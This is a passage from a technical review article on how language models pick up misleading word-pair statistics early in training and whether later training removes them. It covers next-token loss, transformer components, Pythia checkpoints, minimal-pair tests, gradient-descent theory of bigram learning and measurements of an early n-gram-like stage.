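# Spurious token dependencies learned early in language-model training, and whether later training removes them

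## What a spurious token dependency is and how training runs are examined

A spurious token dependency is a learned link between words that helps a language model predict most text but misleads it in the rest. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, because "talk to" has no object. A model that has learned only which word tends to follow which cannot detect the missing object. Both sentences end in the same words, so the ending counts equally in both, and the model's preference depends on whether "irritating" or "about" is more likely after "is". In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" roughly 650 times as often as "irritating" does, so the model gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) use this pair in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* to explain errors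 that appeared early in a small model's training and were still there at the end.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that language models learn word-pair statistics before more complex ones. The effect of later training on misleading word-pair statistics is harder to establish and differs from case to case.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

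A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, a word or a piece of one. At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens to the left. Training compares this output with the token that in fact comes next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so as to make that token a little more probable. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ it is

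L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A model that gives probability 1/4 to each token that actually comes next has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 4, and its uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

The loss is an average over positions, so learning a regularity that helps at a million positions and hurts at a hundred usually lowers it. The loss also depends only on the probability the model gave the token that came next, not on how the model arrived at that probability. An n-gram model, which predicts each token from only the previous n−1 tokens, can therefore get a fairly low loss without representing grammar. The Patrick error is typical of a bigram model, the version that uses only the previous token.

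### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table of embeddings. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each position throughout the network. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that every component reads from and adds its output to.

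Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. The better the query matches a key, the more weight the head gives to that position. Its output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

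After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. It can use a bigram statistic without attention, because the embedding of "is" already contains the information the output matrix uses to raise the logit of "about". Connecting "irritating" with a missing object three words later requires an attention head to move information between those positions.

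To compare two candidate tokens, researchers use the logit difference:

LD = logit(right token) − logit(wrong token)

The sum in the denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels, so LD equals the difference of their log-probabilities. At LD = 1 the right token is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the wrong one; below zero the wrong one is ahead. And because components add to the stream, LD splits into one contribution per component, which is how *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) traces a prediction back to individual layers. (Most transformers rescale the stream before the output matrix, so the split is exact only with that scale held fixed.)

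### What makes a dependency spurious

A token dependency is a learned influence of one token in the context on the probability of another. It is spurious if it lowers the average training loss but favors the wrong answer whenever it conflicts with the relation that determines the right one.

Both halves of the definition can, in principle, be measured. Let L₁ be the model's average loss on training text, and L₀ its loss with the dependency disabled. Let D₁ and D₀ be the average logit differences, with and without the dependency, on test sentences where the dependency and the determining relation favor different answers. The dependency is spurious for that test if L₁ < L₀ and D₁ < D₀. For whole sentences, the difference in log-probability replaces the logit difference. The model may still answer correctly, because another component may outweigh the dependency's effect.

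The rule behind such a dependency is called a shortcut. It is simple and fits most training cases, but it does not capture the relation that determines the answer. One example is "after 'is', expect 'about'".

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tides would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in this sense, but moonlight still predicts the tides reasonably well. Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Most researchers judged a correlation by its effect on the model's performance or by whether a human would have used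 it.

For language models it helps to keep three situations apart.

- **An accident of the sample.** If every Ingrid in the training text happens to be a dentist, a model may link the name to the job. More text cures this.
- **A true statistic that misleads in some contexts.** "About" really does follow "is" more often than "irritating" does, in any large sample of English. More text of the same kind only makes the estimate more precise.
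- **A true statistic that is simply the best prediction.** Given "Patrick is" and nothing else, "about" is a better bet than "irritating", and a model that ranked them the other way round would be a worse model.

Most of the dependencies that researchers have followed through training are statistically real but misleading. Whether a dependency is spurious always depends on the task. The Patrick case belongs in the list twice because its link between "is" and "about" is sound for predicting the third word but harmful for judging the finished sentence.

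Eisenstein (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using restaurant reviews as an example. If reviewers like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlations alone do not show which word matters, and Eisenstein argues that any definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of what the words do.

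In *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026), the choice of task determined which models did better. Arpit generated artificial data in which each numerical variable is computed from its causes, and trained transformers to predict one variable from others listed before it. With a fixed probability (one in ten, for example), the sign of a value flips at random, and every variable downstream is computed from the flipped value. A model that has access to those downstream effects can partly infer whether a flip occurred. Models free to use the effects reached a lower training loss than models barred from using them. But the barred models did better when Arpit scored both against the unflipped value, which depends on the causes alone.

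Arpit concludes that next-token prediction itself teaches models to exploit such tokens and that neither more data nor a larger model can fully solve the problem. This holds for the target Arpit chose, but if the goal had been to predict the flipped value, using the effects would have been correct. The choice of target is less arbitrary for grammar, because speakers broadly agree on which of the two Patrick sentences is English.

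### Checkpoints

To study how a model changed during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at known training steps. The most widely used collection is *Pythia*. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on a large collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. For each version of the data, every size processed the same text in the same order. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The data order is public, so a researcher can look up exactly what a model processed between one checkpoint and the next.

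Results from a single training run may be due to chance, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated Pythia's training nine times for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different random starting weights and data orders. The learning phases came at much the same time in every run. Individual answers were less stable. On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size ended with an agreement of about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The timing of a change during Pythia's training is therefore likely to be similar in a new run, though the result on a particular test item may differ.

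The OLMo family includes larger and newer models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that many kinds of research need more than a model's final weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with checkpoints and data from every stage of development.

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss dependencies that last only a short time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples several model families roughly every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 steps in Pythia. That spacing suits a study of skills that arrive late, but it would miss a shortcut that appeared and disappeared within the first few thousand steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses nine Pythia checkpoints from the first 128 steps, but its OLMo 3 checkpoints jump from step 0 to step 1,000. This difference is one reason so much of the evidence on early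 training comes from small, fairly old models.

### Minimal pairs

The simplest test of a checkpoint uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, which a program generated from templates that linguists wrote. Majority votes of human judges matched the intended answers 96.4 percent of the time.

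Guessing would score 50 percent. A 5-gram model scored 61.2 percent, so counts of short word sequences are enough to pick the right sentence in a fair number of pairs. On the pairs that test ellipsis (the omission of a word the reader can supply), it scored 36.9 percent, well below guessing. This suggests that local counts favour the wrong sentence in those pairs, which makes sets like this a natural place to look for shortcuts.

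Grammar is tested with pairs of sentences, rather than a probability cut-off below which a sentence counts as ungrammatical, because a sentence's probability reflects its message as well as its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A good pair keeps the message nearly constant. BLiMP's pairs do not always do this, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for repetitive structure and implausible meanings. A model's failure on a set of pairs may therefore reflect the choice of words more than any fault in the model's grammar.

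### Removal, suppression and persistence

Behavioural tests show what a model outputs. To find out which component is responsible, researchers interfere with individual components. Ablation means disabling a component or replacing its output with something uninformative, often its average over many other prompts. In activation patching, researchers record a component's output on a second prompt and insert it into the run on the first. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains this procedure for non-specialists. The inserted output, however, contains information from the second prompt. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how models choose between two names, and they used averages in their main test because an inserted name can change the answer by itself. They also transplanted the weights of a single attention head from a late checkpoint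 into an early one, to see how far that head's later learning alone would correct the early model.

Researchers can use these tools to distinguish three outcomes for a shortcut. Removal means that the component that produced the shortcut no longer contributes it to the output. Suppression means that the component still contributes it, but another component outweighs it. Persistence means that the shortcut still decides the output at the end of training.

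A model's correct answers don't show whether training has removed a shortcut or only suppressed it. For example, in an invented model, one component carries the shortcut, a second opposes it, and the logit difference is the sum of their contributions.

| | Shortcut component | Opposing component | Logit difference | Logit difference without the opposing component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
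| End of training: removal | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| End of training: suppression | −2 | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| End of training: persistence | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

The removal model and the suppression model both start at −2 and finish at +1. Their scores could match at every checkpoint in between, and no minimal pair that draws only on these two components would distinguish them. Ablating the opposing component distinguishes them because it makes the right and wrong tokens equally probable in the removal model, while in the suppression model the wrong token becomes 7.4 times as probable as the right one, as it was early in training. Further training that weakened the opposing component, or an unusual prompt that failed to activate it, would have the same effect.

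Real components are seldom this independent. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traces two mechanisms inside one model, one promoting a fact the model has learned and the other a false statement in the prompt, by following the logits that each component produces. Some attention heads lower a token's logit only when earlier components have raised it. If the opposing component in the table worked like that, ablating the shortcut would also remove the opposing contribution, and the logit difference would go from +1 to about 0 instead of the +3 that simple subtraction predicts. A claim that a dependency has been removed also requires testing other components, because one of them may have taken over the same contribution.

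## Why gradient descent learns word-pair statistics first

A transformer can predict the next token from the current one without attention, but to use an earlier token it needs several sets of weights that have learned to work together. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to derive formulas that give a transformer's weights early in training from statistics of the training text alone.

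The model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Each token enters the residual stream as a one-hot vector with one entry per vocabulary item, which is 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others. Each layer has one query-key matrix, which sets the attention weights, and one value matrix, which sets what an attended token adds to the stream.

Training is plain gradient descent. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a weight rises, and at each step every weight moves against its gradient by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. If the weights start at or very near zero, then after s small steps

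output matrix ≈ sη · B

value matrix ≈ ½(sη)² · ΦᵀBᵀ

query-key matrix ≈ ⅛(sη)⁴ · Q

B, Φ and Q are matrices of corpus statistics, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The same approximation applies to every layer. The fractions ½ and ⅛ are the limits for many small steps. While sη is far below 1, its fourth power is tiny, so the output matrix learns word pairs long before attention becomes selective.

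### The first gradient step

The bigram term follows from a short calculation. With all weights at zero, every logit is zero and each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary gets probability 1/|V|. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of token j is the probability the model gave j, minus 1 if j in fact came next. Since the value matrices are zero, the stream at a position holding token i contains only i. The logit of j there is a single weight, the entry in row i and column j of the output matrix. Averaged over the training text, the gradient on that weight is

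P(i)/|V| − P(i)·P(j|i)

where P(i) is the share of positions that hold i, and P(j|i) is the share of those that j follows. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, so after one step it equals η·B(i,j), with

B(i,j) = P(i)·P(j|i) − P(i)/|V|

Im and colleagues call B the bigram mapping. Its entry for tokens i and j is positive if j follows i more often than it would if all tokens were equally likely.

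The frequencies in this example are invented, but they keep the 650 to 1 ratio between the pairs in the Patrick example. Suppose |V| is 50,000 and "is" makes up 1 percent of the text, followed by "about" with probability 0.0065 and by "irritating" with probability 0.00001.

B(is, about) = 0.01 × 0.0065 − 0.01/50,000 = 0.0000648

B(is, irritating) = 0.01 × 0.00001 − 0.01/50,000 = −0.0000001

So the first step raises "about" after "is" and slightly lowers "irritating", even though "irritating" is good English there. The factor P(i) also makes the model learn common words first. A word a hundred times rarer than "is" with the same continuations would have entries a hundred times smaller.

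No other weights move in this step. By the chain rule, the gradient on a value matrix has the output matrix as a factor, and the gradient on a query-key matrix has both the output and value matrices as factors, so the value matrices start to move at the second step and the query-key matrices at the third. These factors also determine the powers of η. The output matrix grows in proportion to sη. The value matrices accumulate a gradient of that size, which gives (sη)²/2, and the query-key matrices accumulate the product of the two, which gives (sη)⁴/8.

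### What the attention layers learn from the corpus

The formulas for the attention layers use two more mappings. The context mapping Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token:

Φ(i,j) = (1/T) · Σₖ (1/k) · Σₘ P(token k+1 is i and token m is j) − μⱼ

Here T is the context length, k runs from 1 to T, m runs from 1 to k, and μⱼ is a constant that makes each column sum to zero. In *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories, "pond" and "lake" have high scores for "fish".

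The interchangeability mapping is Σ = BᵀB. Leaving out the centering terms, its entries are

Σ(i,j) = P(i)·P(j) · Σₖ P(k before i)·P(k before j)

where P(k before i) is the probability that k is the token just before an occurrence of i. Two tokens score highly if they are common and follow the same words, as "happy" and "sad" do.

In the attention path, the value matrix (ΦᵀBᵀ) feeds into the output matrix (B), and their product is ΦᵀΣ. An earlier "pond" therefore raises the logit of "fish" and of words that occur in similar contexts. Attention is still almost uniform at this stage, so the model averages over all the tokens so far, regardless of their order. The query-key statistic, Q, is what first makes attention favor some earlier tokens over others. It scores each earlier token by how well its output through ΦᵀΣ predicts the token that follows the current one.

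### How well the formulas hold

Im and colleagues also proved limits on the error of each approximation, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The table gives these limits for a one-layer model with a context of 200 tokens at sη = 0.05, just below the largest value the proof covers (about 0.051).

| Weights | Leading coefficient | Largest error the proof allows | Error ÷ coefficient |
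|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.15 |
| Value | 0.00125 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| Query-key | 0.00000078 | 0.000375 | 480 |

The output coefficient is 40 times the value coefficient and 64,000 times the query-key coefficient. But the query-key bound is too loose to be informative, because it would hold even if the query-key matrix were still zero. The last column of the query-key row equals 48·T·sη, so at this context length the allowed error is smaller than the coefficient only when sη is below about 0.0001.

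Even the 15 percent figure for the output matrix makes the error look relatively smaller than it is, because the coefficient multiplies B, whose norm is small in ordinary text. If the most common word pair makes up 1 percent of a corpus, the norm of B is at most 0.1. The leading term is then at most 0.005, which is less than the allowed error. For a three-layer model, the proof stops applying even earlier, at an sη of about 0.028.

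In experiments, the predicted weights stayed accurate for much longer than the proof guarantees. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on *TinyStories* with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, and compared learned and predicted weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. This took 3,200 steps, or an sη of 16, more than 500 times the proof's limit. At a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

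Cosine similarity ignores the size of a matrix, so these figures don't test the predicted growth rates. An ablation in the same model gives some evidence about size. Removing the predicted component from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than guessing uniformly among 3,000 words. Removing it from any one value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from any one query-key matrix left the loss at 5.36 or lower. At that point in training, the model depended heavily on word pairs and hardly at all on selective attention.

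These effects are very small at the start. With the invented frequencies above and sη = 0.05, the logit for "about" is higher than the logit for "irritating" by roughly three millionths. The theorem gives the direction in which a model's predictions first shift, but measurements of real training runs are needed to establish when the model behaves like an n-gram model.

### Finding one relevant token among many

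Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, give a reason to think that the order is not an artifact of starting at zero, which matters because real models start from random weights. Their one-layer transformer had to decide whether a string of random length contained a particular symbol, which it had to identify from labeled examples. They proved that if training starts with one gradient step on uniform attention, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol, whatever its initial output weights and even if those weights are then trained perfectly. Taking one step on the output weights first, then one on attention, and then training the output weights again solves the task. When they trained everything together, the output weights singled out the right symbol before attention did.

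Attention also takes longer to learn when it must pick one token from many. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a task in which the input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the right answer is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The model must learn both the transformation and where to look. Let w measure how far its weight matrix has aligned with the correct transformation, and let a be the lead of the last position's attention score over the others. Near the start of training,

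dw/dt ≈ (1 + a)/(T√d)

da/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

Both w and a begin at zero, so at first only w can grow. It grows slowly because uniform attention gives the relevant vector just 1/T of the weight. As w rises, attention shifts toward the last position, which strengthens the signal for w, and the two then speed each other up. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops sharply. The flat stretch lasts for a time roughly proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor, so doubling the context length roughly doubles it. Simulations matched this closely.

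Unlike learning a word pair, learning when "talk to" can lack an object requires the model to search for the word that determines this, because that word's distance from "talk to" varies from sentence to sentence.

Repetition shortens the wait, both within a context and across examples. If the relevant vector appears R times in the context, T/R replaces T in the formula. For repetition across examples, Zucchet and colleagues put one fixed vector in the relevant position with probability p. The model learned to handle that vector sooner, its attention then moved to the right position, and this helped it learn the rest. Their formula divides the wait by √(p²d + (1−p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5.

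The same pattern appeared in standard transformers, though the exponents changed. In one test, the model read a list of key-value pairs and had to return the value for a given key. Doubling the number of pairs multiplied the learning time by nearly five. Repetition within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast. But too much repetition hurt accuracy on lists without repetition. When the key occurs two or more times in a list, a model can answer correctly by returning the most frequent value, so data that help a model learn the right relation can also introduce a new shortcut.

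### Signal, noise and vocabulary size

In Zucchet and colleagues' equations, training follows the average gradient. In practice, each step uses a small batch of text, so a weak dependency can be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, used artificial grammars to measure how much this matters. In these grammars, a root symbol expands into two hidden symbols, each of which expands into two visible tokens. The transformer reads the first three tokens and predicts the fourth. The third token comes from the same hidden symbol as the fourth, while the first two are related to the fourth only through the root.

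In a dense grammar, where each symbol has many likely expansions, the model learned in two stages. It began using the neighboring token after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size |V|, and the full context only after a number proportional to about |V|³. With a vocabulary of 48 tokens, the plateau between the stages lasted until the number of training steps had grown roughly a thousandfold.

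In a sparse grammar, where each symbol has only a few likely expansions, there was no plateau. The model learned to use all three tokens together, in a time roughly proportional to √|V|. So transformers trained by gradient descent don't always learn to use the neighboring token first.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the times for a single pair of tokens with a simple model that stores one logit per pair. It trains with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. When noise dominates, the number of steps is approximately

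steps ≈ (distance × noise) / (η × signal × √batch size)

The signal is the mean gradient for one example, the noise is the standard deviation of that gradient, and the distance is how far the logit must move. In the table, C is the typical correlation between the two tokens, which is the difference between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance.

| Grammar | Signal | Noise | Distance | Steps grow as |
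|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | C | 1/\|V\| | \|V\|²·C | \|V\| |
| Sparse | 1/\|V\| | 1/√\|V\| | log \|V\| | √\|V\|·log \|V\| |

In the dense case, a weaker correlation gives a weaker signal, but the logit also needs to change less, so C cancels. Without Adam's scaling, the times would grow as |V|² for dense grammars and |V| for sparse ones, again ignoring logarithms.

This derivation covers only the neighboring token. The |V|³ figure for the full context was measured with vocabularies of 12 to 48 tokens, and extending it to a real model's vocabulary of tens of thousands would be a guess. English also mixes the two cases, since "is" has thousands of plausible continuations and "according" is rarely followed by anything but "to".

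### Simplicity bias and the neural tangent kernel

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple regularities before complicated ones, a wider pattern that researchers call simplicity bias. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, describe it as a competition in which frequent local patterns dominate the early gradients and delay the learning of long-range dependencies. But "simple" has to be defined independently of what networks learn early, or the explanation is circular.

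One candidate comes from the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for every two training examples, how much a step that raises the model's output on one also raises it on the other. The table can be split into independent patterns of output across the whole training set, its eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the kernel stays fixed during training, as it does for extremely wide networks, and the loss is the squared error, then the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ after time t is

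error(t) = error(0) · exp(−ηλt)

The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues fast. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, 63 percent of the slow pattern's error remains when the fast pattern's error has fallen to 1 percent. A pattern has a large eigenvalue when many examples share it, because the update from each example then helps the network fit the others.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to shortcuts in image classification. In one of their datasets, 95 percent of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95 percent of land birds in front of land, so the background usually predicts the label. They proved that in linear networks, features shared by larger groups of examples have larger eigenvalues. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, labels based on the shortcut matched the leading eigenvectors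 better than the true labels did.

The bigram result fits this account. In a table with one logit per word pair, two positions affect each other only if they have the same current token. The largest eigenvalues therefore correspond to the most common tokens, which is why P(i) appears in B.

### Order of learning and persistence

These theories explain which dependencies a model learns first, but most of them leave open what happens to those dependencies afterward. If the stream held only the current token, the gradient on the weight linking "is" to "about" would vanish once the predicted probability of "about" after "is" equaled its frequency. With attention, a model might keep the large weight and correct for it in sentences like the one about Patrick, which would be suppression. Or it might shrink the weight and use attention to predict "about" where it belongs, which would be closer to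 removal. An approximation that holds near zero weights cannot be used to predict which of these outcomes training will reach.

Im and colleagues did follow a real model, the 1.4-billion-parameter *Pythia*, further into training. Its internal similarities between tokens strongly matched the predicted ones early on. The match then weakened, starting in the earlier layers, though much of it lasted a long time. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary at once, so it can't show what happened to any particular misleading pair.

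Lim and colleagues have the one result here that does concern persistence. They proved that in a linear network trained to the lowest possible squared error, features of larger groups can keep more influence over the output. In the simplest case, where the groups lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a group's feature is

π/(v + π)

where π is the group's share of the data and v is the average variance within groups. With v = 0.1, a group with 90 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.9 and one with 10 percent gets 0.5. With no variance, both get 1. More training would not change these weights, because they already minimize the loss. The imbalance comes from the limits of a linear function, though, and a transformer can learn to treat "is" differently in different sentences.

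## The early stage in which language models behave like n-gram models

Theory covers the first few gradient steps. Measurements of whole training runs show that language models then go through a stage in which their predictions closely resemble those of an n-gram model. They first resemble a unigram model, which ignores context and assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, then a bigram model, and then n-gram models with longer contexts.

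### Similarity to n-gram models during training

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters five times, with different starting weights and data orders. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured the surprisal of the same million tokens of unseen text at each one. A token's surprisal is its loss in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the token.

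The models' surprisals were closest to those of a unigram model at about step 1,000 of 1,000,000, when each model had processed 33 million tokens. Similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order. At step 100, 99.8 percent of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. At step 1,000, 86.5 percent of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences.

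For some tokens, surprisal rose at times during training. Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal and added up the rises to get a "forgettability" score. Word frequency explained 8.3 percent of the variance in this score. The token's 5-gram probability, meaning its probability given the four tokens before it, explained another 14.9 percent. Models forgot tokens more when the tokens were less probable in their immediate context.

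Some of this forgetting reversed gains that came from frequency alone. Of the 122 tokens with very low 5-gram probabilities and very early learning times, 89 percent reached their lowest surprisal within the first 1,000 steps, and their surprisal later rose by more than 2.5 bits. Almost none had ever been much more predictable than under random guessing. Chang and colleagues point out that such forgetting need not make a model worse. An unusual word in the test text can become less probable while the model's predictions as a whole get closer to real text.

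### Artificial text that contains only simple statistics

Similarity to an n-gram model is weak evidence that a network relies on n-gram statistics, because a much better model would also agree with n-gram counts most of the time. Belrose and colleagues tested this more directly by counting single tokens and token pairs in Pythia's training text, then generating artificial text by sampling tokens according to those counts. Text sampled from the pair counts has realistic token pairs but no other structure. A bigram model predicts this text as well as any model can, while a model that relies on the structure of real sentences predicts it less well.

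The counts also give the lowest average loss that any model could reach, which is 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text. Knowing the previous token therefore removes 29 percent of the uncertainty about the next one.

For Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024, 0.7 percent of the way through training. The loss on trigram text leveled off at about the same time without rising. Making the learning-rate warmup ten times longer than Pythia's usual 1,430 steps did not consistently change the shape of the curves in two small models, which is evidence against the warmup explaining the timing.

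After step 1,024 the loss on the artificial text fell again, but this does not mean that the models went back to their early statistics. Early checkpoints of the largest model predicted all positions in a text about equally well, while later ones did better further into the text, probably because they had learned to infer from the preceding tokens what kind of random text they were processing. In the smallest models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to keep early n-gram features alongside more sophisticated ones.

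An n-gram model uses only a few tokens, and those tokens are adjacent. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, varied the number of tokens without requiring them to be adjacent. They made "clones" of a text collection that keep only interactions up to a chosen order. An interaction of order three, for example, is a dependency among three tokens that no sum of separate pairwise effects can reproduce.

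Each clone is new text sampled from a modified transformer trained on the original text. The transformer's attention weights depend only on position, and it squares the values passed between layers. With n layers, it can represent interactions up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so two, four and six layers gave clones of order 3, 9 and 33. The order-3 clone of *TinyStories* contains phrases like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play".

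They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT model on the original stories and tested it on the clones. BERT models predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

| Clone | When the model's loss on it stopped falling much |
|---|---|
| Order 3 | about 10,000 steps |
| Order 9 | about 30,000 steps |
| Order 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer model trained on next-token prediction gave a similar result. Its loss on the low-order clones leveled off within 500 steps but kept falling on the high-order ones. Pythia's loss on n-gram text rose, but the loss on low-order clones did not, so this test gives no sign that the models lost what they had learned first. The sampling method may leave some unwanted correlations in the clones, which Rende and colleagues consider the main limitation of their work.

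### Three predictors across 1,418 checkpoints

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether the n-gram stage is specific to transformers. They studied checkpoints of Pythia and GPT-2 models along with new transformer, Mamba (state-space) and RWKV (recurrent) models. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. The new models had 130 to 169 million parameters and trained on the same text in the same order.

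At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to about 78,000 words in sentences absent from its training data. They then fitted a linear regression:

log p(word) ≈ β₀ + β₁ · log(unigram probability) + β₂ · log(5-gram probability) + β₃ · similarity

Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, according to word vectors from a separate system. At the point where word frequency had its strongest effect, these three predictors explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. In nearly all models they explained at least half of it at every checkpoint after step 32. (The two smallest Pythia models took up to 128 steps to reach that level.)

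In every model, β₁ first rose sharply while β₂ stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it. Then β₁ fell and β₂ rose, and finally both leveled off. From step 80 onward, the predictions of the three new designs correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. This similarity fits the gradient explanation for why models learn word pairs first, since the first step in that explanation requires only embeddings and an output matrix.

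The timing of these changes varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models went through them earlier than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 models went through them later. Models that processed about 0.5 million tokens per step generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, which processed about 2 million, so the amount of text alone does not determine the timing. Smaller models also ended up with a larger β₁ and a smaller β₂, so their final predictions depended more on word frequency.

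### Dependency length

If models learn short contexts first, they should learn individual tokens later when predicting them takes more context. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, which included English, Chinese, mathematics and code. The loss on a single token in a given context usually stayed flat, dropped over a short period and then stayed flat again. They described each curve by

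loss(t) ≈ loss after learning + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where t is the training step, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The middle of the drop, τ, is the token's learning time.

Wang and colleagues defined a token's dependency length as the smallest number of preceding tokens that gives 90 percent of the predictive performance the model reaches with the full context. Average learning time rose steadily with dependency length, up to lengths of more than 256 tokens. The model also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and code later than general text. They made these comparisons separately, so long-range tokens may be learned later partly because they are rarer or appear more often in code.

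Dependency length measures distance, but a bigram model can also fail for other reasons. In the Patrick example, the deciding word is three words before the end, so predicting a token can require the model to represent grammar even when the dependency length is short.

### Whether a simple solution delays a better one

Learning the simple solution first may be harmless, or it may slow down the learning of a better one. Researchers can test this with artificial tasks, in which they can control how useful the simple solution is.

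In Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, each training sequence comes from a different Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random process in which the current token alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Since these probabilities change from sequence to sequence, the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. Suppose the tokens are A and B and the sequence so far is

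A B A B A B B A

Each token occurs four times, so a unigram estimate gives B a probability of 1/2. The bigram estimate counts only what followed A, which was B all three times. Adding one to each token's count, the standard correction for small samples, makes this estimate (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

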